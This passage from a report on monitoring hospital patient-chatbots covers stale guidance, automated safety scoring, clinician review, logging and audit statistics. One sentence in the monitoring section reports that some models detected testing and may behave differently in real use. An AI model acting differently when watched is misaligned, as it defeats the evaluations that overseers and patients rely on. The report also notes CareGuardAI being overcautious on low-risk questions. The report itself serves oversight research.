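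Newer models do not seem to make semantic entropy more useful. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) used seven sets of questions, mostly on general knowledge and finance. For 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations, depending on the set, all the sampled answers meant the same thing. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62.

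*Calibrated?* (2026) describes entropy as the most consistently calibrated way to measure uncertainty in clinical question answering, although *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that no method succeeded in every clinical setting. Entropy is sensible as an extra warning, as in *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026), which sends diagnoses with high entropy for further review before the user sees them. Low entropy should never be a reason to skip checking whether an answer is supported.

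### CareGuardAI

In *CareGuardAI*, Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026) built a complete system for screening patients' questions. Its first part, the controller, uses a small model to sort each question by type of risk and look for signs of vulnerability, such as pregnancy. If important facts are missing, the controller can ask the patient multiple-choice questions about symptoms, urgency and medical history. It then gives GPT-4o-mini instructions for the reply, such as not to prescribe.

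Another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gives the reply two scores from 1 to 5. The clinical safety score is adapted from an international standard for the risks of medical devices and ranges from minimal risk to a threat to life. The hallucination score is the higher of two ratings, one for factual faults and one for faulty reasoning. The system releases the reply only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it returns the reply to GPT-4o-mini with feedback, for up to three rounds. If the reply still fails, the system blocks it and advises the patient to consult a professional. The process takes 13.8 seconds on average.

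Under this release rule, unlike with an average, a good safety score cannot make up for a bad accuracy score. To see what each part contributes, the researchers removed one part at a time and ran the system on 200 questions from MedHallu, a test of medical hallucinations.

| Version | Both scores 2 or lower | Safety score 3 or higher | Hallucination score 3 or higher | Replies rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
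| Without the controller | 39.0% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 0% |
| Without the hallucination score | 58.0% | 1.0% | 42.0% | 18.5% |
| Without the safety score | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 60.5% |
| Full system | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The second row gives the clearest support for using two scores. Without the hallucination score, the system blocked only 1% of replies, though 42% had a hallucination score of 3 or higher when the researchers measured it. The other rows are harder to interpret. The version without the controller rewrote nothing, so its 39% may be partly due to replies not getting a second attempt. Adding the safety score gives each reply another test to pass, which should lead to more rewriting, yet the share of rewritten replies fell from 60.5% to 0.5%.

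A larger problem is that software assigned the scores. The 99.5% is the share of replies that passed the automated scoring, so it doesn't show how many a doctor would judge safe and correct. In a separate test, the hallucination score had an AUROC of 0.77, and the researchers report that it was less sensitive to plausible errors. They also list the lack of a clinician in the system as a limitation.

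The scores can also favour vague replies. In the paper's main example, a woman six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. GPT-4o-mini on its own replies that regular or high doses are usually inadvisable, but that doctors may recommend a low dose for women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. It also tells her to ask her doctor. The paper rates this reply as high risk, with a safety score of 4. The approved version says little more than that aspirin is sometimes used, can carry risks and should be discussed with her doctor or midwife. Many clinicians would probably prefer the first reply. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that the system can be too cautious with low-risk questions.

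CareGuardAI is also poorly suited to catching stale answers because its scorer is not given a current guideline. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, three months before the joint guidance on GLP-1 drugs. The scorer could therefore accept the old advice to pause the drugs and mark the current advice as an error. A hospital could correct this by giving the scorer the relevant approved passages, so that the hallucination score would measure whether those passages support the answer.

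### Approval by a clinician

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, describe how drafting worked at a large Dutch hospital in 2024. Software sorted each patient message into one of four categories (general, results, medications or paperwork). GPT-4 then wrote a draft using the message, the instructions for that category, and selected facts from the patient's record, such as age, allergies, medicines and future appointments.

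The clinician saw the message and the draft together and chose whether to start from the draft or a blank reply. Clinicians who started from the draft could edit it freely but could not send it directly from that first screen. Other systems work similarly and place the draft in the clinician's inbox.

One argument for having a clinician approve every answer is accountability. A clinician who sends a message takes responsibility for it, and the patient knows whom to contact if it is wrong. Relying on a software check instead divides that responsibility among the hospital, the vendor and the model's developer. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review from November 2026, holds that a clinician should review and edit every draft before it is sent.

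The other part is knowledge of the patient. In the primary care setting of *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, the drafting model had access to the patient's medications but not the clinic notes. The researchers found shortcomings in how the drafts gathered information, such as in their follow-up questions, in 52 of 139 general messages. A doctor who remembers that a patient plays down her symptoms will read "a bit sick" differently than software would.

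In one example from the Dutch study, a patient who had caught norovirus needed to send in a stool sample. The draft confirmed that the virus can remain in the stool for three weeks and advised waiting until then. The clinician advised waiting four weeks instead, and added that a high result might call for further cultures. No support check would have produced that plan, because it depended on what the clinician intended to do next.

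### How often clinicians use the drafts

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. Changes to the model's instructions raised the rate from 12% to 20%. The improvement was clearest among physicians, who preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

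The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so staff had extra text to look at for messages that needed no answer. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts shortened turnaround time by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds per message. The effort of reviewing the drafts may cancel out that gain. The researchers suggest that future systems write drafts only for messages likely to benefit.

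Other hospitals report similar rates. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers studies in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. In the 17.5% study, use later rose to 35.8%, but clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

The Dutch figure looks much higher, at 58% of 919 replies, but it counts every reply that clinicians started from the draft, and in most of these they replaced nearly all of the text. Only 227 replies, a quarter of the total, had at least a 10% word match with the draft. These took a median of 153 seconds from reading to sending, compared with 157 seconds for replies that started blank, so the drafts saved no meaningful time. Use by department ranged from 21% of replies in oncology to all 27 in orthopaedics.

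Clinicians may discard a draft because it is too long, has the wrong tone or answers a message that needs no reply, so low use does not prove that they were catching errors. Low use does mean that much of the early experience with approval comes from clinicians who wrote most of the final text themselves, which is a stronger safeguard than reading someone else's.

In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written each reply. Drafts from Epic, the company whose records software many hospitals use, averaged 2.95 out of 5. A hospital-run system scored 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the clinicians judged that its drafts needed less editing. As drafts improve, clinicians will probably send more of them with few changes, and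 the value of their approval will depend more on how carefully they read drafts that are usually right.

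## The view that the running service must be watched

An assistant that passes every test on its first day can give stale advice a few months later, even if nobody at the hospital has changed it. A medical society may revise its guidance, the vendor may update the model, or patients may start asking about a new drug that the library does not cover. People who hold this view support the other remedies but expect each to weaken over time, so they want staff to keep looking for bad answers for as long as the service runs.

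Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, make the case by comparing language models with older hospital AI. A program that predicts sepsis, for example, learns from one group of patients and becomes less accurate as the patients change, so hospitals know to expect a decline. A general language model isn't trained for one clinical task or one group of patients, so its performance is harder to predict. Its performance varies with the wording of the instructions, the age of the model's knowledge and the setting. The hospital may not know when a vendor has changed the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its replies.

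Government researchers have reached a similar position. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers to write *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They point out that most testing before release takes place in controlled conditions, and that a model can give different responses to the same input. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

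Monitoring finds a bad answer only after the patient has read it. How much this matters depends on how quickly she acts. A correction can still reach a patient whose operation is two weeks away, but it will probably come too late for a patient with chest pain who reads that she can wait until Monday. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for checking urgent advice before it goes out. It is much better suited to stale answers, because a check against an outdated library will pass them every time.

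### What regulators advise in late 2026

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, said that makers of AI-enabled devices should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after release, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalizing it a priority for the coming year and planned a first draft of its advice on generative AI (Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

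In August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes three forms of monitoring the agency is considering. A manufacturer could repeat its benchmark tests at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real answers, or track signs that performance is getting worse. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. It also asks how manufacturers should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model.

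Existing device rules fit these products badly. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that US quality rules require new verification when a design changes, but a generative product can drift without a design change. Lenz also doubts that the FDA will readily accept monitoring in place of certainty before release, since it has suggested this for other devices but been reluctant to do it. The FDA's discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency leaves open whether it would need new legal powers (*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the paper had attracted more than 500 comments with conflicting advice by November. British regulators are still developing their approach too (RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for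 regulating genAI*).

Even when the device rules are finished, they might not cover many patient services. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive in September 2026 described most generative AI tools as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". The standards institute's report catalogues problems but sets no requirements. Participants in its workshops complained that they had no standards to monitor against and no clear plan for handling problems they found.

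There is also disagreement about who should do the monitoring. Provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) has developers track drift and stability, while the organizations that adopt a product watch its effects on workflow or users. That division seems right for a hospital's assistant, because only the vendor knows when it has changed the model, and only the hospital knows which handout is current and which patients have received it. A contract can require the vendor to announce model changes in advance.

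### What to record for each answer

Without a record of each answer, staff cannot find the patients who received a bad one or work out what went wrong. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose a common format, MedLog, with nine fields that can hold what a hospital needs to know about an answer. The entries below are invented and continue the example of the patient due for a knee replacement.

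| MedLog field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Header | Event number; 9 March 2026, 10:02 |
| Model | Name and version from the vendor; version of the library searched |
| User | The patient, through the hospital's portal |
| Target | Her record number |
| Inputs | Her question; version 14 of the standing instructions |
| Internal artifacts | Two passages from version 2 of the GLP-1 handout; appointment and medication lookups, each with its result and time |
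| Outputs | The reply as she saw it; result of the support check for each claim |
| Outcomes | She wrote to the preoperative clinic on 10 March |
| Feedback | None |

The outcome for a draft reply should include the final text and whether the clinician sent, edited or discarded the draft. If clinicians keep deleting the same sentence from drafts, the document it came from may need correcting.

If a reply gives the old advice to stop a week before surgery, the log can help show why. If the passages came from version 1 of the handout, the fault is in the library. If they came from version 2, the model failed to follow them. An empty list of passages suggests the search found nothing and the model answered from memory.

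MedLog creates its record when the model starts work, so even failed requests are recorded, and adds outcomes and feedback when they become available. Noori and colleagues tried it in four clinical settings, none of which involved a patient chatbot. The largest was a New York program that predicts whether patients will attend appointments. It produced 2.9 million records in 244 days, so the volume of records need not be an obstacle.

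A trial in an intensive care unit in Bern exposed a fault in software meant to warn of circulatory and respiratory failure. As a patient's last laboratory result got older, from under 2 hours to over 22, the predicted risk fell, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Staff could not see at the bedside that old data was making the software falsely reassuring. An assistant that reads an out-of-date medication list could fail in the same way.

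### Finding stale answers

The service first needs an index that lists, for each version of a document, the answers that used it. Whenever the assistant draws on a passage, the software adds the answer's event number to the entry for that version. When the lead anaesthetist replaces the GLP-1 handout, staff can list every answer that drew on the old one. The index will miss answers that the model gave from memory, so staff also need to search the stored replies for the old advice. An automated judge can do this search if it has both versions of the handout.

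Staff should also keep a set of fixed questions whose correct answers have changed. For example, they could store "How many weeks before my operation do I have to stop semaglutide?" with the old answer (one week) and the points that a current answer must contain, including the risk factors. The software runs these questions every night and alerts someone if the old advice returns. This is the best chance of noticing an unannounced model update. The set should include some questions whose answers have not changed, because a new model might avoid stale advice by refusing to answer anything.

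Fixed questions cover only the changes somebody thought to include, so before any update goes live, the hospital can also replay a larger collection of real questions from the log and compare the new answers with the old. Staff testing a new model reuse the stored passages and tool results so that only the model differs, but they have to run the search again to test a new library. Most differences will be harmless changes of wording. A judge can pick out the answers whose advice has changed, and a clinician can decide whether the change is right.

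Expiry alarms use the review date in each document's record. The software warns the document's owner some weeks before that date and again when it passes, and it can list first the documents most often used to answer patients' questions. Whoever follows the societies' announcements should be able to trigger the alarm by hand when guidance changes before a review is due.

The last step is to correct what patients have already read. Suppose the assistant gives 400 answers a week based on the GLP-1 handout, and the old version stays in use for three weeks after the guidance changes. If each answer went to a different patient:

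patients to contact = answers per week × weeks of delay = 400 × 3 = 1,200

Each day of delay adds about 57 patients to contact. The hospital in the earlier example took about nine weeks to replace its handout, so it would have to contact 3,600.

The 1,200 patients do not all need the same message. If every patient asks two weeks before surgery, about 400 have already had their operations. Another 400 will have theirs within a week, and staff should probably phone them. The remaining 400 have time to read a written message, though staff need to check that they have opened it. The message should state what the earlier answer advised, what has changed and whom to contact. It should not simply tell patients to restart the drug, because some have risk factors the surgical team needs to consider. Patients with diabetes who have already paused the drug may also need advice about their blood sugar.

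### Looking for rare failures

Other failures don't come from an outdated document, so staff have to find them by reading answers. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often the service goes wrong, but it is an inefficient way to find rare errors. If a share p of answers is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If a hospital reviews 300 randomly chosen answers and all are good, it can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its answers are bad. The same rule gives the limit of about 1 in 130 for Hartford HealthCare's pilot of 400 conversations.

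Hartford's clinicians review about 20 conversations a day. If they chose the conversations at random and found nothing wrong for 150 days, they would have 3,000 clean reviews and an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of bad answers. Getting to 1 in 10,000 would take more than four years. The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every bad answer and that the service stays the same throughout. If reviewers catch only 60% of bad answers, the limit rises from 3/n to 5/n. After a major model update, the count should start again.

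Hospitals can find dangerous errors sooner by reviewing extra answers on risky topics, such as stopping a medicine. They then have to allow for the uneven sampling when they estimate the overall error rate. In this invented week, reviewers read 100 answers from each group.

| Topic | Answers sent | Reviewed | Found bad | Estimated bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping or changing a medicine | 500 | 100 | 6 | 30 |
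| Everything else | 9,500 | 100 | 1 | 95 |

Reviewers checked 100 of the 500 answers on risky topics and found 6 bad ones, which gives an estimate of 30 in that group. They also checked a random sample of 100 from the other 9,500 answers and found 1 bad one, which gives an estimate of 95. The estimate for the whole service is therefore 125 bad answers in 10,000, or 1.25%. This is lower than the 3.5% found among the 200 reviewed answers because reviewers checked a larger share of the risky ones. The figure of 95 rests on a single bad answer, and the true number could be anywhere from a handful to about 500. The hospital still needs the random sample, because the list of risky topics reflects what its staff already worry about.

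Combining reports from different services can also reveal a rare fault. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses one model for three kinds of summary, including discharge instructions for patients. Each service has too few reports of missing information to show a pattern. By combining the reports, the hospital finds that the model drops information when its input exceeds a certain length, and it can then shorten the input for all three services.

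### Correcting the rate for an imperfect check

Software can check far more answers than clinicians can, but the share it flags is not the share that is bad. It flags some good answers and misses some bad ones:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

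Suppose a check with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of answers. The true rate is then 0.03/0.55, or about 5.5%. The approximate counts for 1,000 answers are as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 33 | 22 | 55 |
| Good answers | 47 | 898 | 945 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Only 33 of the 80 flags, or about 41%, are correct, so a nurse who reviews them may start to dismiss them too quickly. The software also failed to flag 22 bad answers, so reviewers should sample the answers it cleared as well.

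The estimate is very sensitive to the specificity. With a specificity of 0.97, the same flag rate would imply a true rate of 8.8%, and with 0.93, only 1.9%. To measure specificity to within two percentage points, clinicians would have to grade about 450 good answers. In this example, a flag rate below 5% would give a negative estimate of the true rate, which usually means that the specificity figure no longer fits the answers the service is giving.

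The flag rate may also jump because a vendor has updated the automated judge, even if the assistant's answers are no worse. Kellogg and colleagues want judges to have their own validation and continuing oversight. A hospital can keep a set of answers graded by clinicians and run the judge on them after each update. It also needs separate figures for different tasks, because *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that judges' reliability varied substantially between tasks. A later section covers judges' measured accuracy.

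### The same question, different answers

A patient who asks a chatbot the same question twice may get noticeably different answers. Pu, Chang and colleagues measured these differences in *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), using answers they collected in April and August 2026. They asked GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 each of 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical consultation website, three times in ChatGPT and three times through the API, the programming interface that most researchers use for testing. Every run was a fresh session without earlier conversations or medical records. They also tested ChatGPT's health section with GPT-5.3.

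The overlap score for two answers was the number of items that appeared in both divided by the number that appeared in either. It ranges from zero, when the answers cite no page in common, to 100%, when they cite the same pages. Only GPT-5.4 had web search, so the figures for webpages and websites come from that model.

| Items compared | Repeat runs in the same setting | ChatGPT compared with the API, GPT-5.4 |
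|---|---|---|
| Webpages cited | 17–18% | 11% |
| Websites cited | 39% | 30% |
| Clinical concepts added to the question | 59–66% | 59% |
| Levels of care named, such as self-care or emergency care | 69–75% | 71% |

On average, two answers that each cite five webpages would share only one or two of them. The medical content was more stable, but runs often differed in the levels of care they mentioned, which may matter most to a worried patient. These figures are not error rates, because the researchers did not grade accuracy and two different answers can both be reasonable.

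Because of this variation, an audit that asks each question only once is unreliable. If a model gives the old semaglutide advice in one run out of five, an auditor who asks once will miss it 80% of the time, and one who asks three times will miss it about half the time. An auditor needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A hospital that replays questions after an update also needs to ask each one several times, because one changed answer may be due to chance. Checking citations once is even less informative, since the next patient will probably see mostly different pages.

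Auditors who use the API may also be testing a different product from the one patients use. GPT-5.3 asked for more information in 76% of its answers in ChatGPT but in only 54% through the API. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 52% in ChatGPT and 77% through the API. An API audit of whether a chatbot asks about recent dose changes could therefore have underestimated how often GPT-5.3 does so in ChatGPT and overestimated it for GPT-5.4. Pu and colleagues want regulators to make developers give researchers access that reproduces what consumers see. A hospital can check its own assistant more easily, by setting up test patients and asking the questions through its portal.

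OpenAI has since released newer models, so the exact figures are out of date. The conditions were also unusually uniform. Real users have conversation histories, saved preferences and sometimes linked records, so the answers they receive could vary more.

### What patients report

Patients sometimes notice problems that reviewers miss, especially when an answer conflicts with what their surgeon told them. The FDA's outside advisers suggested in November 2024 that monitoring could include regular review of chat transcripts, error reports to the manufacturer and a central database for those reports (RAPS). A report button beside each answer could attach the event number, so staff could open the full record without asking the patient to remember the answer.

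A lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety. The patient who pauses her injection on outdated advice has no reason to complain, because the answer looks professional and nothing obvious goes wrong. Staff in the preoperative clinic are more likely to notice that several patients have stopped a drug without being asked to, so they also need a way to report it. Complaints are best used to decide which answers to examine first. They cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because the people who complain are not a random sample. Audits of real conversations, discussed in a later section, give a better estimate of how often errors occur.

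### Keeping records without exposing patients

Logging patients' health questions puts their privacy at risk. Rao and colleagues describe a conflict between protecting users' privacy and keeping enough detail to understand a problem. Removing names does not fully resolve this conflict, because the times and details of activity can still help someone identify a user.

MedLog stores less data by keeping compact records for general monitoring and detailed ones only for selected cases, such as a random sample or high-risk events. A hospital that wants to correct stale answers still needs to record at least the patient, the date and the document version for every answer, or it will not know whom to contact. It can delete the full conversations sooner than these records, but staff will then be less able to search for stale advice that came from the model's memory.

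Access can also be limited by having reviewers read answers without names, while a separate team holds the key that links event numbers to patients and uses it only to send corrections. Fixed questions can use invented patients. The privacy problem is harder across organizations, and *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* warns that separate data stores may limit monitoring. If a chatbot's advice leads to a hospital admission, as with the man who replaced his table salt with bromide, the company has the conversation but the hospital has the record of the outcome.

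### When to switch a topic off

A hospital should decide in advance when the assistant must stop answering questions on a topic, and who can give the order. Otherwise staff may spend days discussing a fault while the assistant repeats it. Some events justify stopping at once, such as a confirmed answer that could cause serious harm, or a change in guidance that makes the current handout wrong. If a medication lookup fails, the assistant may only need to stop answering questions that depend on it. For less serious errors, the hospital can set a limit on the estimated true error rate rather than the raw rate of flagged answers.

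Switching off one topic is usually safer than closing the whole service, because patients lose less, but it still creates work. If a nurse needs five minutes for each of the 400 weekly questions about GLP-1 drugs, the hospital needs about 33 more hours of nursing time a week. If it cannot find that time, patients will wait, and some will turn to a general chatbot that may give them the same outdated advice. Kellogg and colleagues add that staff who rely on a model can lose the skills to work without it, which makes it harder to take the model offline. They recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI.

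While the topic is off, one named person should be responsible for finding the cause. The fix often doesn't require a new model, and Kellogg and colleagues suggest first trying changes to the instructions, the tools or the retrieval library. Before switching the topic back on, staff should repeatedly run the question that exposed the fault, replay related questions from the log and have a clinician read the results. They should then add the failed question to the fixed set, so that the nightly test will catch the fault if a later update brings it back.

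## Does a model with current guidance pass it on correctly?

People who want every answer checked expect a model to repeat old advice from its training, or to leave out part of the new advice, even when it is given the right text. If they are right, a hospital could keep a perfect library of guidance and still send patients bad answers.

Researchers test this by finding guidance that has changed and asking models about it. Some tests give the model only the question, which measures what it retained from training. Others also supply the revised guidance, and the difference in results shows how much having that text helps.

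### Old advice in a model's memory

Older guidance tends to appear more often in training text because people have had longer to cite, summarise and repeat it. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, measured this for reviews by Cochrane, which pools the evidence on medical questions and updates its reviews as new trials appear. They searched for the title of each review in the training text of OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish their data. Titles of older reviews tended to appear more often.

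A model's answers can therefore be out of date even on guidance that was revised before its knowledge cutoff. Even when the training text includes the revision, far more of it may still repeat the old version.

Vladika and colleagues turned 16,501 Cochrane reviews into a set of questions called MedRevQA. A small OpenAI model wrote each question and reduced the review's conclusion to one of three verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information). The 512 questions whose verdict changed in a later review make up a second set, MedChangeQA. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, while the 2019 update concluded that they may help a little.

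The researchers put the questions to eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025. Average scores on MedRevQA were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it, although the models' training text ran into 2023. On MedChangeQA, the models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing among the three verdicts would produce the outdated one a third of the time, so this result mostly shows that the models knew little about the questions whose answers had changed. The models' explanations are better evidence of stale memory, because they often cited reviews that were many years old.

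The TempoMed-Bench test more clearly separates ignorance from outdated knowledge. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (May 2026) collected successive versions of guidelines from the same organisations and used a language model to find recommendations that had changed. They turned these into 721 multiple-choice questions. Each question describes a case, names the guideline and its year, and offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible but wrong alternatives, and "I don't know". The table shows how often five of the models chose each option with no source to consult. Rows don't add up to 100% where a model gave an unusable reply.

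| Model | Current | Outdated | Wrong alternatives | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3% | 17.9% | 10.6% | 25.2% |

When GPT-5 picked a wrong recommendation, it picked the outdated one 84% of the time. Guessing among the three wrong recommendations would have given 33%. Some of the difference may arise because real former guidance looks more sensible than an invented alternative, but one would also expect it from a model that has learned both the old and the current guidance. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 almost never gave a "don't know" answer. GPT-4o gave one much more often, but it also gave the current recommendation much less often.

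Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the knowledge cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because newer guidelines appear less often in training text, which is consistent with the Cochrane counts.

The models were also poor at dating guidance. When the researchers asked what an earlier version of the guideline had recommended, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level for current guidance. They also asked whether the old and new recommendations were valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from one to the other at the right point in only 3.6% of cases, apparently 2 out of 55. This is a problem for the idea that a model could learn to lower its confidence in its knowledge as that knowledge ages, since a model that cannot identify when its advice was current has little basis for the adjustment.

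*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* (2025) seems to contradict the gradual decline. It tested models with 363 multiple-choice questions on what changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline. Accuracy rose sharply once a model's training text was recent enough to include the newer version. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B all scored over 90%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, which have earlier cutoffs, did much worse.

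GPT-4o scored over 90% on the COVID-19 questions but 45% on TempoMed-Bench. The subject probably explains much of the difference. COVID-19 treatment received so much attention that a new version of the guideline would have spread across the web within months, while a revised guideline on a rare tumour may take years to be widely discussed online. The two older models were also less capable in general, so the jump can't all be due to their cutoffs. For patients, a general chatbot's memory is therefore likely to be most current on well-known subjects. The use of GLP-1 drugs before surgery is a fairly well-known subject, but the old advice about it is also well known.

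*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes DriftMedQA, a test built from 195 recommendations in current HIV and diabetes guidelines. The researchers wrote a contradictory version of each recommendation, for instance by moving an age limit from 60 to 70, so despite the test's name, the altered advice was not taken from older guidelines. A model then wrote 4,290 patient scenarios based on the two sets, and seven models released in 2024 had to endorse or reject the advice in each. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the altered advice.

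Because the researchers invented the "outdated" versions, the models could not have learned them from old guidelines. The published version of the paper renames the test ConflictMedQA, which is a more accurate name. The result should be grouped with the experiments on false premises, where models also accepted wrong details in professional wording. It is still relevant to stale answers, because a patient who has read the 2023 advice will often include it in her question.

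### Searching compared with supplying the document

Letting a model search is the obvious remedy if its memory is unreliable. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two sets of biomedical search tools and report that accuracy rose by as much as 14.14 percentage points, on questions about historical guidelines. On current guidance, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.15 points, the largest in the comparison, to a gain of 5.6, both with GPT-5. These figures are uncertain because GPT-5's score without tools is 79.7% in this comparison but 70.7% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

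In one failure the researchers traced, the model's web search found the right guideline, on a rare tumour of the digestive tract, along with other documents, but the model answered wrongly. Vladika and colleagues had more success by adding the summary of the top result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, to each MedChangeQA question. This raised the scores of five models by 3 to 16 points out of 100, though none scored above 43.

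In a November 2026 Google study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues compared letting a model search with giving it the right document. They found 140 topics with real changes in advice between the December 2025 and September 2026 editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians, and generated 630 patient scenarios that depend on those changes.

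In one scenario, a 57-year-old man has mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. The old advice was to start medication at a risk of 10%, so he would have been advised only to change his diet and habits. The new threshold is 7.5%, so he should now also start medication.

Seven Gemini models wrote a plan for each scenario, and another run of Gemini graded whether the plan followed the current advice. The models also wrote plans for 3,200 scenarios about medical guidance in general, whether or not it had changed. The table gives the average share of acceptable plans across the seven models.

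| What the model received | Guidance in general | Newly revised guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Only the scenario | 77.4% | 70.9% |
| Web search results | 78.2% | 75.5% |
| The full current document | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| A short excerpt from the current document | 92.5% | Not tested |

When the models answered from memory, they did 6.5 points worse on newly revised guidance than on guidance in general. The difference shrank to one point when they had the current document. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of scenarios differ and the grader had extra instructions for the revised guidance. But it suggests that these models don't keep giving old advice once they have the new text. Most of the remaining errors seem to come from the ordinary difficulty of applying a long document to one patient.

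The last row of the table supports this reading. A full document covers many kinds of patient, and the model sometimes applies the rule for the wrong one. In one case, a patient with back pain and foot weakness needed a scan at once. With the full document, the model usually delayed the scan, following a rule for uncomplicated back pain. With only the relevant excerpt, it ordered the scan in most runs. The researchers picked the excerpts themselves, so a hospital that relies on search to find them will do less well. The hospital can still help by writing separate, short handouts for different groups of patients, as long as each handout keeps its own exceptions.

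Because models tend to follow the text they are given, an out-of-date library is dangerous. When Bergamaschi and colleagues supplied an outdated edition of the guidance, all seven models did worse than with no document. Supplying the wrong region's edition also hurt their performance, so a hospital that follows the European advice on GLP-1 drugs can't count on a model to detect that a retrieved page is American. With no document, the models did 11.1 points worse on the international versions of scenarios than on the US versions. Supplying the right regional edition roughly halved this gap.

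Giving a weak model current guidance can make it more likely to agree with wrong advice. Wu and colleagues measured how often a model endorsed both versions of a recommendation when it endorsed at least one. For Llama 3 8B, this rose from 45% to 70% when the model received the two closest passages from the current guidance. The model may have treated a passage on the same subject as confirmation. Extra training to prefer the current version, combined with retrieval, reduced the figure to 26%. But the researchers trained the model on the same 195 pairs they used to build the scenarios, so the experiment does not show whether such training would help with the next revision.

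### Noticing a change and passing on all of it

An answer can follow the new guidance in general and still leave out the part that matters most to the patient. ChronoEvo, the dataset behind *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, measures this. Researchers at the University of Minnesota released it in October 2026. They started from the guideline histories collected for TempoMed-Bench and had GPT-5 compare the full text of earlier and later versions. GPT-5 listed the changed recommendations, then checked each one against both texts in a separate step. This left 1,709 revisions from 308 guideline updates.

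The experiment has three conditions, which differ in what the model receives:

- **Closed book:** only the clinical topic.
- **Prior only:** the topic and the earlier recommendation, with its year.
- **Full evidence:** the topic, the earlier recommendation and the supporting text from the updated guideline.

In the full-evidence condition, the model's task is to update the earlier recommendation. The detailed grades cover only this condition, so they measure how well models use new text but not how much the text improves their answers.

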